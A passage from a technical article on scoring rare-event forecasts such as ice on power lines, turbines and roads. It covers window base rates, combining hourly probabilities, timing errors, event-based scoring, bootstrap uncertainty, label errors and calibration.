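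How strongly the event clusters determines where the base rate falls between these limits. With rime in 3.68% of hours, the limits for a 24-hour window are 3.68% and 88%. If hours were independent, the base rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.0368)²⁴, or 59%. Bodnar and colleagues report 8.7%. If both rates describe the same data, a window with any rime contains about ten hours of it on average (24 × 0.0368 / 0.087).

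The length of icy spells explains most of this. Suppose that spells last *D* hours on average and that at least *H* − 1 ice-free hours separate them. With one window starting every hour, a spell of *d* hours overlaps *d* + *H* − 1 windows, so

window base rate = π × (*D* + *H* − 1) / *D*

The table applies this to an hourly rate of 3.68%.

| Average length of an icy spell | Base rate, 6-hour window | Base rate, 24-hour window |
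|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22% | 88% |
| 6 hours | 6.7% | 18% |
| 17 hours | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 48 hours | 4.1% | 5.4% |

The reported 8.7% corresponds to spells of about 17 hours. An icy window contains only ten of these hours on average because many windows start or end partway through a spell. If short gaps interrupt the ice, the 17 hours apply to a group of spells rather than one unbroken spell.

Seasons also cause clustering, but they have a smaller effect here. If all the rime formed in half the year and the hours within that half were independent, 42% of the year's windows would still have ice. Only long spells can bring that share down to 8.7%.

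A window has a higher base rate than a single hour, and this alone raises precision and AP. The forecast with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 had a precision of 0.38 at the hourly base rate, but would reach 0.60 at the window base rate. A model's AP for windows should therefore be compared with the AP of climatology for the same windows, not with the model's AP for single hours.

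### From hourly probabilities to a window probability

A model that gives a probability *p* for each hour needs a rule for combining them. Bodnar and colleagues use the product formula:

*q* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*)

Each factor (1 − *p*) is the probability that one hour stays free of ice. Their product is the probability that the whole window is ice-free, and 1 minus the product is the probability of ice at some point in the window. The multiplication is valid only if the hours are independent once the forecast is known.

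If the hours aren't independent, each factor after the first has to be the probability that an hour is ice-free *given that all earlier hours were*. Weather persists, so an ice-free morning makes an ice-free afternoon more likely. These conditional probabilities are therefore usually higher than 1 − *p*, which makes the true chance of an ice-free window higher than the product that assumes independence, and *q* too high.

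A two-hour example shows the error. If each hour has a 30% chance of ice, the formula gives a chance of ice in at least one hour of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Suppose the second hour has ice 85% of the time when the first does. The chance of ice in both hours is then 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. The chance of ice in at least one is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.255 = 0.345, or 34.5%, so the formula overstates the risk by about half.

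The error grows with the length of the window. If two of an ensemble's ten weather-model runs produce ice during the same 12 hours of the next day, the probability of ice in each of those hours is 20%. The product formula combines these into a 93% chance of ice during the day. But only two of the ten runs have ice that day, so the ensemble's probability for the day is 20%.

The formula causes less error with confident forecasts, and it is exact if every hourly probability is 0 or 1. It goes wrong when the forecaster is uncertain about something that affects many hours at once, such as whether a cloud bank will reach the ridge. In an extreme case, the forecaster knows only the average hourly rate of 3.68%. Putting that rate into the formula for each of 24 hours gives 59%, almost seven times the reported frequency of icy windows.

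AP depends only on the order of the forecasts, so window probabilities can be far too high even when AP is 0.72. But the formula can also change the order. For example, one day might have a 20% chance of a cloud bank that would ice the line for 12 hours, starting at an unpredictable time. Each hour then has a 10% chance of ice, and the formula gives 92% for the day. On another day, only one hour is at risk, with an 80% chance of ice, and the formula gives 80%. The first day therefore ranks higher, although ice is four times as likely on the second.

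One way to avoid the problem is to count the ensemble runs that produce the event at any time in the window, which keeps the dependence between hours within each run. Flora and colleagues similarly take the maximum of each storm-intensity variable over the window in each run before summarizing the ensemble. One can also train a model to predict directly whether the event occurs in the window. If only hourly probabilities exist, one can adjust *q* to match the observed frequency of icy windows. This corrects the average error, which matters to anyone who sends out crews at a fixed probability threshold, but a single adjustment curve for all days cannot correct the ranking of the windows.

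### Timing errors

Suppose ice forms on a line from hour 10 to hour 15 of the day, and the forecast has six hours of ice but starts them too late. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Forecast error | Single hours | 6-hour blocks | One 24-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours late | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
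| 6 hours late | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the forecast is six hours late, the hourly score counts six misses and six false alarms and gives no credit for forecasting a spell of the right length on the right day. The 24-hour window gives full credit. The result for 6-hour blocks falls in between and depends partly on where the boundaries lie, because a one-hour error can still cause a miss if it moves the forecast ice from one block to the next.

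For rime on power lines, Bodnar and colleagues report hourly F1 scores of 0.40–0.45 during the first 24 hours, compared with 0.07 for always forecasting "ice". When they scored 6-hour windows, which they consider closer to how Hydro-Québec works, F1 was higher and varied less with lead time. The higher base rate probably explains only a small part of the gain. If icing spells last about 17 hours, the base rate rises from 3.7% to 4.8%, which would lift an F1 of 0.42 to about 0.45 if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. Most of any larger gain would come from counting forecasts as correct even when their timing is off by a few hours.

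In the case of the November 2024 line collapse, an operator could have acted on the model's forecasts one to three days ahead without knowing the exact hour when ice would first form. At one icing station near the line, the hourly probabilities were already high in the forecasts of November 16. They stayed high in later runs and peaked on November 18–19, when the longest icy spell occurred.

A second station only 11 km away had short, intermittent ice, and the model gave it much lower probabilities. Forecasts for severe storms usually allow location errors large enough to remove this contrast. Flora and colleagues count a grid point as having severe weather if anyone reported a tornado, large hail or damaging wind within 36 km of it. They also accept reports from up to 15 minutes before or after the 2–6 hour window, because reported times can be wrong. Models trained with a radius of 9 or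 18 km had little or no skill.

A wider radius raises the base rate, just as a longer time window does. A circle with a 36 km radius covers 16 times the area of one with a 9 km radius, so the base rate can be up to 16 times as high, depending on how closely the reports cluster. One isolated report makes about 50 points on the 9 km grid count as events. The wide radius is reasonable for a regional outlook, but a 40% chance of severe weather within 36 km means a much lower chance at any one farm or substation. A utility would have to rescore the forecasts at the scale of its equipment before using them at that scale.

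### Turbine ice at a fixed hour and in a window

Bodnar and colleagues scored the turbine forecasts on whether ice occurred in the single hour 24 hours after issue (the fixed target) and on whether any ice occurred in the 24 hours after issue (the window).

| Turbine icing forecast | AP, fixed lead of 24 hours | AP, any ice in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GFT-HQ | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Climatology | 0.62 | 0.62 |
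| Physical index | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The index uses weather data for the hours being forecast, so lead time cannot explain its low score at the fixed hour. The low score must come from the difficulty of matching ice hour by hour. One likely reason is that the index estimates how fast ice is growing, while the turbine record shows lost power. A blade can stay iced and lose power for many hours after the ice stops growing. The index is zero during those hours, but over a whole day it can still detect the period when the ice formed.

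The model and climatology each score the same on both targets, which is harder to interpret. AP tends to rise with the base rate, which should be higher for the window. The study gives a single base rate of 13%, which can be right for both targets only if every icy window has ice in all 24 hours. Comparing the lifts on the two targets requires both base rates. If turbine ice came in spells of 17 hours, like the rime, an hourly rate of 13% would mean a window rate of about 31%, and GFT-HQ's lift would be 5.6 at the fixed hour and 2.4 in the window. If 13% is the window rate instead, the same spells would give lifts of about 13 and 5.6.

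The model's lift over climatology is 1.18 both for one particular hour a day ahead and for the whole day. That is a good result for the fixed-hour forecast, because the whole-day window also includes hours much closer to when the forecast is issued.

Turbine F1 scores for single hours also decline only modestly with lead time, from about 0.65 at short leads to 0.58 after 72 hours. They are higher than the rime scores partly because turbine ice is more common. Always forecasting "ice" gives an F1 of 0.23 at a base rate of 13%.

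### Ice that is already there

A window that begins at the time of issue includes hours that are easy to forecast. The windows used by Bodnar and colleagues start with the hour of issue. Rime is present in 3.68% of hours and 8.7% of windows, and every window that starts with ice counts as icy. If both base rates describe the same data, 42% of the icy windows (3.68 / 8.7) already have ice in their first hour.

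An operator could identify these windows from the station's ice sensor. Suppose someone forecasts ice with certainty when the sensor shows ice in the first hour, and gives all other windows the same low probability. The first group has a precision of 1 and contains 42% of the events. Adding the remaining windows lowers precision to the base rate:

AP = 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.087 = 0.47

That is well above climatology's 0.37, and it requires no forecasting. If the window starts an hour after the sensor reading, some spells will have just ended, and AP falls to about 0.43 for 17-hour spells. GFT-HQ's 0.72 is still much better, and more impressive because the model normally runs without the sensor readings. But this kind of persistence would have been a stronger baseline than climatology.

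Bodnar and colleagues call the 0.72 a score for "day-ahead" detection, which overstates how far ahead most of the events are. When icy spells last 17 hours and are well separated, about 55% of the 24-hour windows that contain ice have it within the first six hours. The window score doesn't show whether a model is accurate for the full day or excellent for six hours and poor afterwards. Reporting recall by the hour when ice first appears would show the difference, as would starting the window later, for example to cover hours 12 to 24.

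The late start also suits users who need time to respond. If a crew takes six hours to reach a line, a correct forecast of ice in the next hour comes too late to help. Flora and colleagues leave out the first two hours to fill the gap between short-range warnings and the outlooks that forecasters issue earlier in the day.

### Forecasting the onset

Another way to exclude ice that is already present is to forecast only new ice. Yi and Seo (2026) did this for South Korean expressways in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*. They used three winters of one-minute readings from 121 roadside weather stations, which recorded 2,427 onsets, or changes in the road surface from dry, wet or snowy to icy. To keep sensor flicker from creating extra events, they merged icy periods less than an hour apart and required at least ten minutes of ice in total.

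Every half hour when the road was free of ice, a set of decision trees estimated the probability that ice would start to form within the next 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours. The inputs were the current surface temperature and humidity, the temperature change over the past hour, and measures of earlier cooling, frost conditions and freeze–thaw cycles. Yi and Seo tested the model on stations left out of the training data.

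| Window for a new onset | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.817 |

The ROC area falls as the window grows, even though a longer window allows larger timing errors. Each extension adds onsets that are further away and harder to predict from current conditions, and here this outweighs the extra tolerance. Continuing ice, which is easy to predict and could mask the decline, is excluded.

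Lengthening the window also raises the base rate more for onsets than for ice in general. An onset is a single moment, so a window twice as long contains almost twice as many. At a separate set of 127 stations on roads prone to ice, an onset followed within three hours in 1.38% of cases and within six hours in 2.43%, a ratio of 1.8. For rime in 17-hour spells, the same doubling would raise the base rate by only 16%.

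At the original stations, the base rate for three hours was 0.88%. A model that used only surface temperature had an AP of 0.015. Adding humidity raised AP to 0.042, and the full set of inputs raised it to 0.085. That is 9.7 times the base rate, a higher lift than the rime forecasts achieved, although their AP was 0.72. The two lifts do not show which model is better, because the road-ice model has a much higher maximum lift and gets no credit for ice already on the ground, while the rime model has to forecast up to 24 hours ahead.

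Separating an event's onset from its continuation can also change conclusions about lead time. Many of the outage records Golkar and colleagues used date from after the storm had passed, because a county can remain without power for days. When they counted only outages near their onset, the loss in crew placement from forecasting three days ahead instead of one became statistically significant.

### Scoring events instead of cases

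With a forecast every half hour and a three-hour window, up to six forecasts can precede a single onset, and ordinary recall counts each of them as a separate event. An operator is more likely to ask whether there was any warning before the ice formed. Event-based scoring therefore counts an onset as detected if at least one alert came within the permitted period before it.

Yi and Seo set the alert threshold so that the model detected 80% of onsets in this sense.

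| Window | Onsets detected | Median time from first alert to onset | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 80% | 151 minutes | 3.96 |
| 6 hours | 80% | 246 minutes | 3.57 |

The six-hour forecasts appear better on both counts, despite their lower ROC area, because a longer window gives the model more chances to detect each event. There are 48 forecasts a day, so the 3.96 false alarms for the three-hour window correspond to a false positive rate of 8.3%. Random alerts at this rate would have six chances to detect each onset and would detect 1 − (1 − 0.083)⁶, or about 40%, of them. The six-hour window gives twelve chances, and random alerts at its false positive rate of 7.4% would detect about 60%. The model's 80% detection rate is therefore much further above chance for the three-hour window.

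An alert counts only if it falls inside the window, so the longest possible lead time is the length of the window, three or six hours. A model that issued an alert at every half-hour step would have a lead time of 150 to 180 minutes for the three-hour window. The temperature-only model had a longer median lead time than the full model, 157 minutes against 151, but raised almost four times as many false alarms. Because issuing alerts more often can lengthen the lead time measured from the first alert, lead time should be reported with the false alarm rate.

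False alarms also need a counting rule. Yi and Seo count each half-hour step separately, so four false alarms in a day could be four isolated alerts or one alert that lasted two hours. The single long alert would probably cause a road crew less trouble.

Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, set out a fuller set of rules. They forecast periods of mildew risk in a vineyard, using fungicide treatments as a sign of risk. A new event begins on the first risk day after at least five days without risk. The model has to predict, on a risk-free day, whether an event will begin three to seven days later. The rules are as follows:

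- An event counts as detected if at least one alert came three to seven days before it.
- The lead time runs from the earliest of these alerts.
- Alerts on consecutive days form one episode.
- An alert that misses the permitted period by one or two days is a near miss, not a false alarm.

The near-miss rule makes sense because a grower may spray a few days before or after the risk rises. It also lowers the number of reported false alarms, so the evaluator has to state the tolerance.

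Dimitrovski and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given day is a risk day, which is the more common target, and then checked how well the models' alerts predicted new events. The test year had eight events. The values for the decision trees are averages over five training runs.

| Model and training target | Precision-recall area on its own target | Events detected, of 8 | Alert days |
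|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, daily status | 0.403 | 7 | 52 |
| Logistic regression, onset | 0.307 | 6 | 46 |
| Decision trees, daily status | 0.467 | 5 | 37 |
| Decision trees, onset | 0.350 | 6 | 41 |

The decision trees trained on daily status had the largest area but detected the fewest events. Risk periods last several days, so a model can score well on daily status by identifying periods that are already under way. Logistic regression, however, detected more events when trained on daily status, though it also produced six more alert days. The results support checking onsets separately, but eight events are too few to show which training target is better.

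Event counts can also hide a loss of skill. When the forecast period moved from 3–7 days to 5–10 days ahead, one neural network's precision-recall area fell from 0.387 to 0.206. Yet the average number of events it detected rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.6, because it issued more alerts and the period in which they could count was longer. A simple climatology based on the calendar month detected six of the eight events with 42 alert days, so event-based scores need a baseline as much as AP does.

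The number of events depends on how an event is defined. The test year has nine events if a new event must follow three risk-free days, but only three if it must follow seven. An icing study also needs a rule for whether ice that melts at noon and returns in the evening counts as one event or two. Without that rule, a per-event recall of 80% has no clear meaning.

### Comparing lead times fairly

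A score usually gets worse as the lead time grows, but part of the change can come from differences in the cases being scored. Archives of past forecasts have gaps, so the one-day and five-day forecasts may cover different dates. If the five-day forecasts for a stormy week are missing, the base rate at that lead time is lower, and AP tends to fall for that reason alone. Golkar and colleagues therefore compared lead times only on the 4.7 million combinations of county and six-hour window that had a forecast at every lead time.

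On these shared cases, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.121 at 24 hours to 0.065 at 120 hours. The base rate cannot explain the drop, because the cases are the same. Climatology scored 0.047 at every lead time, so the model's lift over climatology fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

The time of day can cause a similar distortion. GFT-HQ's runs start at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, so its forecasts for 24 hours ahead apply to those same four hours, while those for 27 hours ahead apply to 03, 09, 15 or 21 UTC. Bodnar and colleagues attribute regular ups and downs in their wind errors to this effect. An icing score could vary similarly if ice is more common or easier to predict at certain hours. Comparing leads that differ by a multiple of six hours avoids the problem.

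The inputs must also be limited to what a forecaster would have had at the time of issue. It is easy to make mistakes with variables that summarize recent conditions, such as rainfall over the past 72 hours. If an analyst matches this total to the date of the outage instead of the date of the forecast, it includes rain that had not yet fallen when the forecast was issued. For a forecast 120 hours ahead, all 72 hours fall after the time of issue, and the variable partly measures the storm the model is supposed to predict.

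To measure the effect of this error, Golkar and colleagues built it on purpose into the model that used only land data.

| Timing of the land data | Precision-recall area, 24 hours ahead | Precision-recall area, 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the outage (wrong) | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Time of issue (correct) | 0.045 | 0.037 |

Correcting the timing reduced the score by 42–53%, depending on the lead. At 120 hours, the wrongly timed land data appeared to predict outages better than the weather forecasts alone, which scored 0.063, but the correctly timed data did worse than both the weather forecasts and climatology.

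A score that does not drop as the lead time increases from one day to five, as in the first row, is a reason to check the inputs. Golkar and colleagues suggest correlating each variable's value at the time of issue with its value at the time of the event, which does not require training a model. For soil moisture, the correlation was still 0.93 at 120 hours, so using the wrong date makes little difference. For 72-hour rainfall, it fell from 0.78 at 24 hours to 0.05 at 120 hours.

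Yi and Seo ran a related check on weather maps of the area around each road station. In a test that separated onsets from ice-free times at stations the model had not seen, maps for the same moment raised the ROC area by 0.021, and maps from three hours earlier raised it by 0.013, more than half as much. Publication delays can also matter. The land data in the outage study come from a reanalysis published with a delay of several days, so a forecaster could not have had even the correctly timed values on the day.

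## Uncertainty from clustered events and imperfect labels

The AP of 0.72 for rime on power lines comes from a single 17-month test period, and another 17 months of weather would have given a different value. The size of the difference depends mainly on how many separate icing episodes the period contained, because the hours within one episode largely repeat each other. The score also depends on the record of when ice formed, which contains errors.

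### Thousands of hours, a few dozen episodes

The 14 high-altitude stations in Quebec produced about 174,000 station-hours during the test period. If 3.68% of those hours had rime, about 6,400 were icy. If each icy spell lasted 17 hours, there were about 380 spells at single stations. The stations also share weather. If every spell covered all 14 stations, there would be only 27 independent episodes. The real number is higher, since even stations 11 km apart can differ sharply, but it is a small fraction of 6,400.

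A forecaster who misjudges one cloud bank is wrong for every hour and every station under it, so one mistake can appear in the data as a hundred misses. Overlapping windows increase the count further. With a new forecast every six hours, consecutive 24-hour windows share 18 hours, and a single icy hour counts as an event in four windows.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information remains. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, and two cases in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

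effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 6,400 icy hours come in episodes of 238 (17 hours at each of 14 stations), with a correlation of 0.3 between hours in the same episode. The effective sample size is then about 89. Adding 14 more stations under the same weather would double the number of hours but raise the effective sample size by less than one, so increasing it substantially requires more episodes.

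### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets at random from the existing one. The ordinary version draws single cases and treats them as independent. The block bootstrap draws whole storms or weeks:

1. Divide the test period into blocks long enough to contain a whole storm, keeping all sites in the same block together.
2. Draw as many blocks as the data contain, with replacement, so that some weeks appear several times and others not at all.
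3. Pool the cases from these blocks and recompute the score. For a lift, recompute the base rate as well.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and sort the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

In an invented example, a forecaster issues 12 hourly alerts in each of four storms, and 12, 10, 2 and 0 of them are correct. Precision is 24/48, or 0.50. If the 48 alerts were independent, the standard error would be 0.07. Resampling whole storms gives 0.21, because nearly all the alerts were correct in two storms and nearly all were wrong in the other two.

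The outage study by Golkar and colleagues had a similar ratio. They measured the share of outages, weighted by severity, that fell in the 10% of counties the model ranked highest during the worst tenth of the test year's six-hour windows. These 72 windows came from only 18 storm weeks, with three in a typical week and 14 in the busiest. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the share was 36%, with a 95% interval of 26–45% from resampling storm weeks. Resampling the windows independently would have made the intervals about a third as wide. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 72 windows carried roughly as much information as eight independent ones.

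The team warns that even these intervals are probably too narrow, because a bootstrap with so few blocks tends to understate uncertainty. It also cannot produce a kind of storm that is missing from the data. Hurricane Helene alone supplied 10 of the 14 windows dominated by tropical cyclones, so the team drew no conclusions about crew placement for that hazard. The next year may also bring a different mix of storms, since tropical cyclones accounted for 448 outage windows in 2023 and 1,783 in 2024. The turbine icing forecasts have the same limitation, because their 13-month test period covers little more than one winter of icing.

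*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested interval methods on simulated texts grouped by author, which resemble hours grouped by storm. Formulas gave accurate intervals only with two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the small number of groups. With 18 groups, the second correction replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.11. Anglin also compared two bootstraps, one that draws whole groups and a hierarchical one that draws groups and then cases within them. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate when groups were moderately sized, but its intervals were too wide when each group had only a few cases.

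### Comparing two forecasts on the same storms

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two forecasts, because much of their width comes from which storms happened to be in the sample, and both forecasts usually do poorly in the same weeks. It is better to compute both scores on each resample and take the interval from their differences.

Golkar and colleagues did this for pairs of lead times. The selected counties contained 32% of outages (interval 26–38%) three days ahead and 24% (17–31%) five days ahead. The intervals overlap, and if the two estimates were independent, the interval for their difference would run from about −2 to 17 percentage points, so the loss could be zero. The paired interval is 4 to 12 points, which excludes zero.

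Pairing helps most when two forecasts have much in common. The 2.9-point difference between one and two days ahead was statistically significant, but the larger 4.0-point difference between one and three days ahead was not. The team explains that neighboring lead times share more of the same forecast runs, so more of the variation cancels.

The method works the same way for the area under a precision-recall curve. In a simple model with three wind variables, replacing forecast winds with analyzed winds raised the area from 0.046 to 0.053. The interval for the gain was 0.001 to 0.014, so the improvement is probably real but could be very small.

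### Dependence in the severe-storm studies

Flora and colleagues tested their 2026 severe-storm forecasts on 3.11 million grid points, but these came from about 340 forecasts for 33 test cases, most of them single days. Each forecast covered four hours and a new one started every hour, so consecutive forecasts shared three hours. The team sorted the start times into four blocks, with the times in each block four hours apart, so forecast periods within a block did not overlap. Each of 100 resamples drew data from one block.

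This deals with overlapping periods, but other kinds of dependence remain. One storm report marks about 50 neighboring grid points as events, and two forecasts from the same afternoon can fail for the same reason. Resampling whole days would be a stricter test. With 100 resamples, each end of a 95% interval depends on only two or three values. The decision trees scored significantly higher than the neural network, but the team doubted that the difference was meaningful. With millions of grid points, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

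Flora and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary bootstrap even though their 30-minute forecast periods started every five minutes and overlapped heavily. They checked a small subset by hand, found correlations of about 0.2 for some of the model's inputs, and concluded that the intervals would not be much too narrow. That may be optimistic, because 13 such periods start within the first hour. If they all had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the effective sample size would be smaller by a factor of 3.4 and the correct intervals would be 1.8 times as wide. However, the width of the intervals depends on the correlation between forecast errors, and the correlation between inputs is only a rough guide to that.

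### The sampling error of average precision

AP has a large sampling error even when cases are independent. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, point out that precision varies most at low recall, where it is calculated from only a few alerts. Whether the highest-ranked case is an event can change the whole left side of the curve.

They compared four kinds of interval on simulated data and recommended two simple formulas over the bootstrap and over ten-fold cross-validation, which estimates the error from the spread of ten separate scores. The simpler formula treats AP like a proportion:

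AP ± 1.96 × √(AP × (1 − AP) / *R*)

Here *R* is the number of events, not the number of cases, so a million extra ice-free hours do not narrow the interval. For the 20-case example, with an AP of 0.60 and three events, it gives 0.05 to 1.15, which is impossible at the upper end. The second formula avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds:

ln(AP / (1 − AP)) ± 1.96 / √(*R* × AP × (1 − AP))

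Converting the two ends back to the original scale gives an interval of 0.13 to 0.94. The lower end is below the base rate of 0.15, so three events are too few to show that the forecast has any skill.

Both formulas assume independent events. Bodnar and colleagues published their APs without intervals, but putting different event counts into the second formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty for rime.

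| What counts as one event | Number of events | 95% interval around an AP of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| An icy 24-hour window at one station | 2,500 | 0.70–0.74 |
| An icy spell at one station | 380 | 0.67–0.76 |
| An icy spell shared by all 14 stations | 27 | 0.53–0.86 |

Climatology's AP of 0.37 for rime is well below even the widest interval, so the model's advantage is unlikely to be luck. For turbine icing, the model's AP is 0.73 and climatology's is 0.62. With 30 independent episodes, the interval around the model's AP would be 0.55–0.86, which includes climatology's score. Determining whether the model is better for turbine icing would require a paired comparison of the two forecasts, storm by storm.

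Other methods use more of the data. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) sorts the forecasts into bins, estimates how much each bin's count would vary by chance, and converts this into a standard error for AP. It also allows for chance variation in the base rate. Another method fits one bell curve to the scores of the events and another to those of the non-events. Boyd and colleagues found that this method converges to the wrong area under the curve if the scores do not follow bell curves. In *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a more flexible version. Its intervals were at least as accurate as those of the alternatives, even when the scores did not follow bell curves.

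With about ten events, AP is also biased, and most of the methods that Boyd and colleagues tested tended to overestimate the area. Low scores are hard to interpret too. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had only 13 solid lesions among the 468 in their validation set. AP for the solid lesions stayed at what they call the "noise floor", and they concluded that they needed more data before trying a different model.

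The bootstrap can fail completely at this sample size. If a forecaster detects all eight events in a test year, every resample also has a recall of 100%, and the interval has zero width. Anglin recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. For eight out of eight, it gives 68–100%. In the vineyard forecasts, the best models detected seven of eight events, which gives an interval of 53–98%, and a monthly climatology detected six, which gives 41–93%.

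### Missing and false labels

More data narrows these intervals but does not correct errors in the record of events. Suppose a fifth of all icy hours are missing from the record at random, and a forecast flags exactly the hours that had ice. One alert in five then looks like a false alarm, and the measured precision is 0.8. If instead the record includes every icy hour, but a fifth of the hours it marks as icy had no ice, the same forecast appears to miss those hours.

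| Error in the record | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of icy hours are missing | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A fifth of recorded icy hours had no ice | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Randomly missing events do less harm to comparisons. They lower the base rate and every forecast's measured precision by the same factor, so lift over random and the ratio of two APs stay about the same in a large data set. The ROC area barely changes either. At a base rate of 3.68%, the unrecorded hours give the perfect forecast a false positive rate of only 0.8%.

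Evaluators can correct for unlabeled events if they know how many there are. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) tested this on 20,000 events and 20,000 non-events, with only 5% of the events labeled. The method estimates the full curve from the labeled events and an assumed share of events among the unlabeled cases. Its bounds were wider for the precision-recall curve than for the ROC curve, especially at low recall. Precision depends directly on the assumed share, so a rough guess is of limited use.

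Real omissions are seldom random. Flora and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the tornadoes in the central United States went unreported between 1975 and 2016. They argue that their models look worse than they are because forecasts of unreported tornadoes count as false alarms. But if people report more tornadoes near towns, a model can also score better by learning where the towns are. Golkar and colleagues found a similar problem in outage records. The event rate was 1.3% in the quarter of the data with the most complete reporting and 4.6% in the quarter with the least complete, because utilities that seldom report do so mainly when something goes wrong. They removed one input, the share of missing records in each county, because it ranked among the most important predictors but measured only reporting habits.

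### Why the physical index fell behind climatology for turbines

Label errors may help explain an odd result in the Quebec study. The physical icing index had a higher AP than climatology for rime on power lines (0.53 against 0.37) but a lower AP for turbines (0.50 against 0.62). Bodnar and colleagues attribute this partly to the turbine labels, which record lost power rather than ice. Their estimate of each farm's potential output accounts for electrical losses and for turbines sheltering one another from the wind, but a shortfall caused by repairs or an order to reduce output could still be labelled as ice.

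Such errors would favor climatology if they recurred at the same farms or in the same months. Climatology comes from past labels, so it includes any regular pattern in them, whatever the cause. GFT-HQ was trained on the same kind of labels. The index uses only weather and gets no credit for predicting a shortfall that ice did not cause.

In the vineyard study by Dimitrovski and colleagues, the labels came from fungicide records, and growers often spray by the calendar. Models given only the date detected up to seven of the eight events, while models given only environmental data did much worse. The labels for two mildews that need partly opposite weather agreed on 98.9% of days, which suggests that the labels reflected spraying habits more than disease.

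For power lines, the labels suit the index unusually well because the probe's cycles show when ice was growing, which is what the index estimates. These labels are also imperfect, because if ice takes three hours to complete a cycle, only the third hour counts as icy.

Label errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the base rate for turbine windows is 13%, a perfect icing forecast would score as low as 0.50 only if more than half of the recorded icing were false. The index's limits may also contribute. It counts water in clouds but not freezing rain, which can also ice blades, and its weather data come on a grid of about 25 km, which is too coarse to resolve single ridges. Some wind farms may also have much more ice than others, which would raise climatology's score even without label errors.

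Hydro-Québec could narrow down the causes by applying its icing rule to July. Any shortfall the rule flags as ice in that month has another cause, and winter labels are probably least reliable at the farms where this happens often. Cameras on a few turbines would provide a direct check.

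## From a ranking score to a decision to act

AP depends only on the order of the forecasts, but an operator who sends out a crew whenever the forecast chance of ice reaches 25% acts on the probability itself. In the 20-case example, nine forecasts are at 25% or higher, and ice formed in two of those hours. Halving all 20 probabilities keeps their order, so AP stays at 0.60, but only four forecasts now reach 25%. The same two icing hours are among them, so the operator makes two wasted trips instead of seven.

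### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if ice forms on about 20% of the occasions when they give a 20% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual check is a reliability diagram, which groups similar forecasts and plots the observed frequency in each group against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. When events are rare, nearly all the points lie near the lower-left corner, so Golkar and colleagues used logarithmic axes for their outage forecasts. Their probabilities were well calibrated across four orders of magnitude, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.121 a day ahead. Good calibration therefore doesn't imply a good ranking. Even a constant forecast at the base rate is calibrated, although it can't rank one occasion above another.

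The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the mean of (*x* − *y*)², where *x* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score for one forecast is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when *x* = *p*. Such a score is called proper, meaning that forecasters can't improve their expected result by stating a probability they don't believe. Loveday and colleagues show that the critical success index isn't proper.

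They also ran a simulation in which the true chance of an event varied between 0 and 50%, with an average of 12.5%. One forecaster gave the true probabilities, a second halved them and a third doubled them. All three had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.275, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125. The third forecaster did worse than a constant forecast of the 12.5% base rate, which would score 0.109. A fourth added random noise to the true probabilities, which lowered the area to 0.224 and gave a Brier score of 0.108.

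For rare events, even an uninformative forecast can have a Brier score that looks excellent. At the 0.88% base rate of the road-ice forecasts, always giving a probability of zero scores 0.0088. Evaluators therefore usually report the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over a constant forecast at the base rate. The full model of Yi and Seo had a Brier skill score of 0.041, compared with 0.019 for a version that used only current temperature and humidity. The full model's AP was 9.7 times the base rate, which sounds much more impressive than a 4% reduction in squared error, although both figures describe the same forecasts.

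### Class weights and recalibration

Training methods for rare events can damage calibration. Many programs let the user give events extra weight so that non-events don't dominate training. A weight of *w* is roughly equivalent to including each event *w* times, which multiplies the odds of a well-fitted forecast by *w*. At a base rate of 0.88%, a weight of 113 would balance events and non-events. A true chance of 0.88% would then be forecast as 50%, and 5% as 86%. An operator with a 20% threshold would send out a crew when the true chance was as low as 0.2%. If weighting changed only the odds, AP would stay the same because the ranking would not change.

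Yi and Seo set up a comparison of three versions of their road-ice model:

- one that gave extra weight to icing onsets;
- one without weights;
- the unweighted model with its probabilities corrected by isotonic regression.

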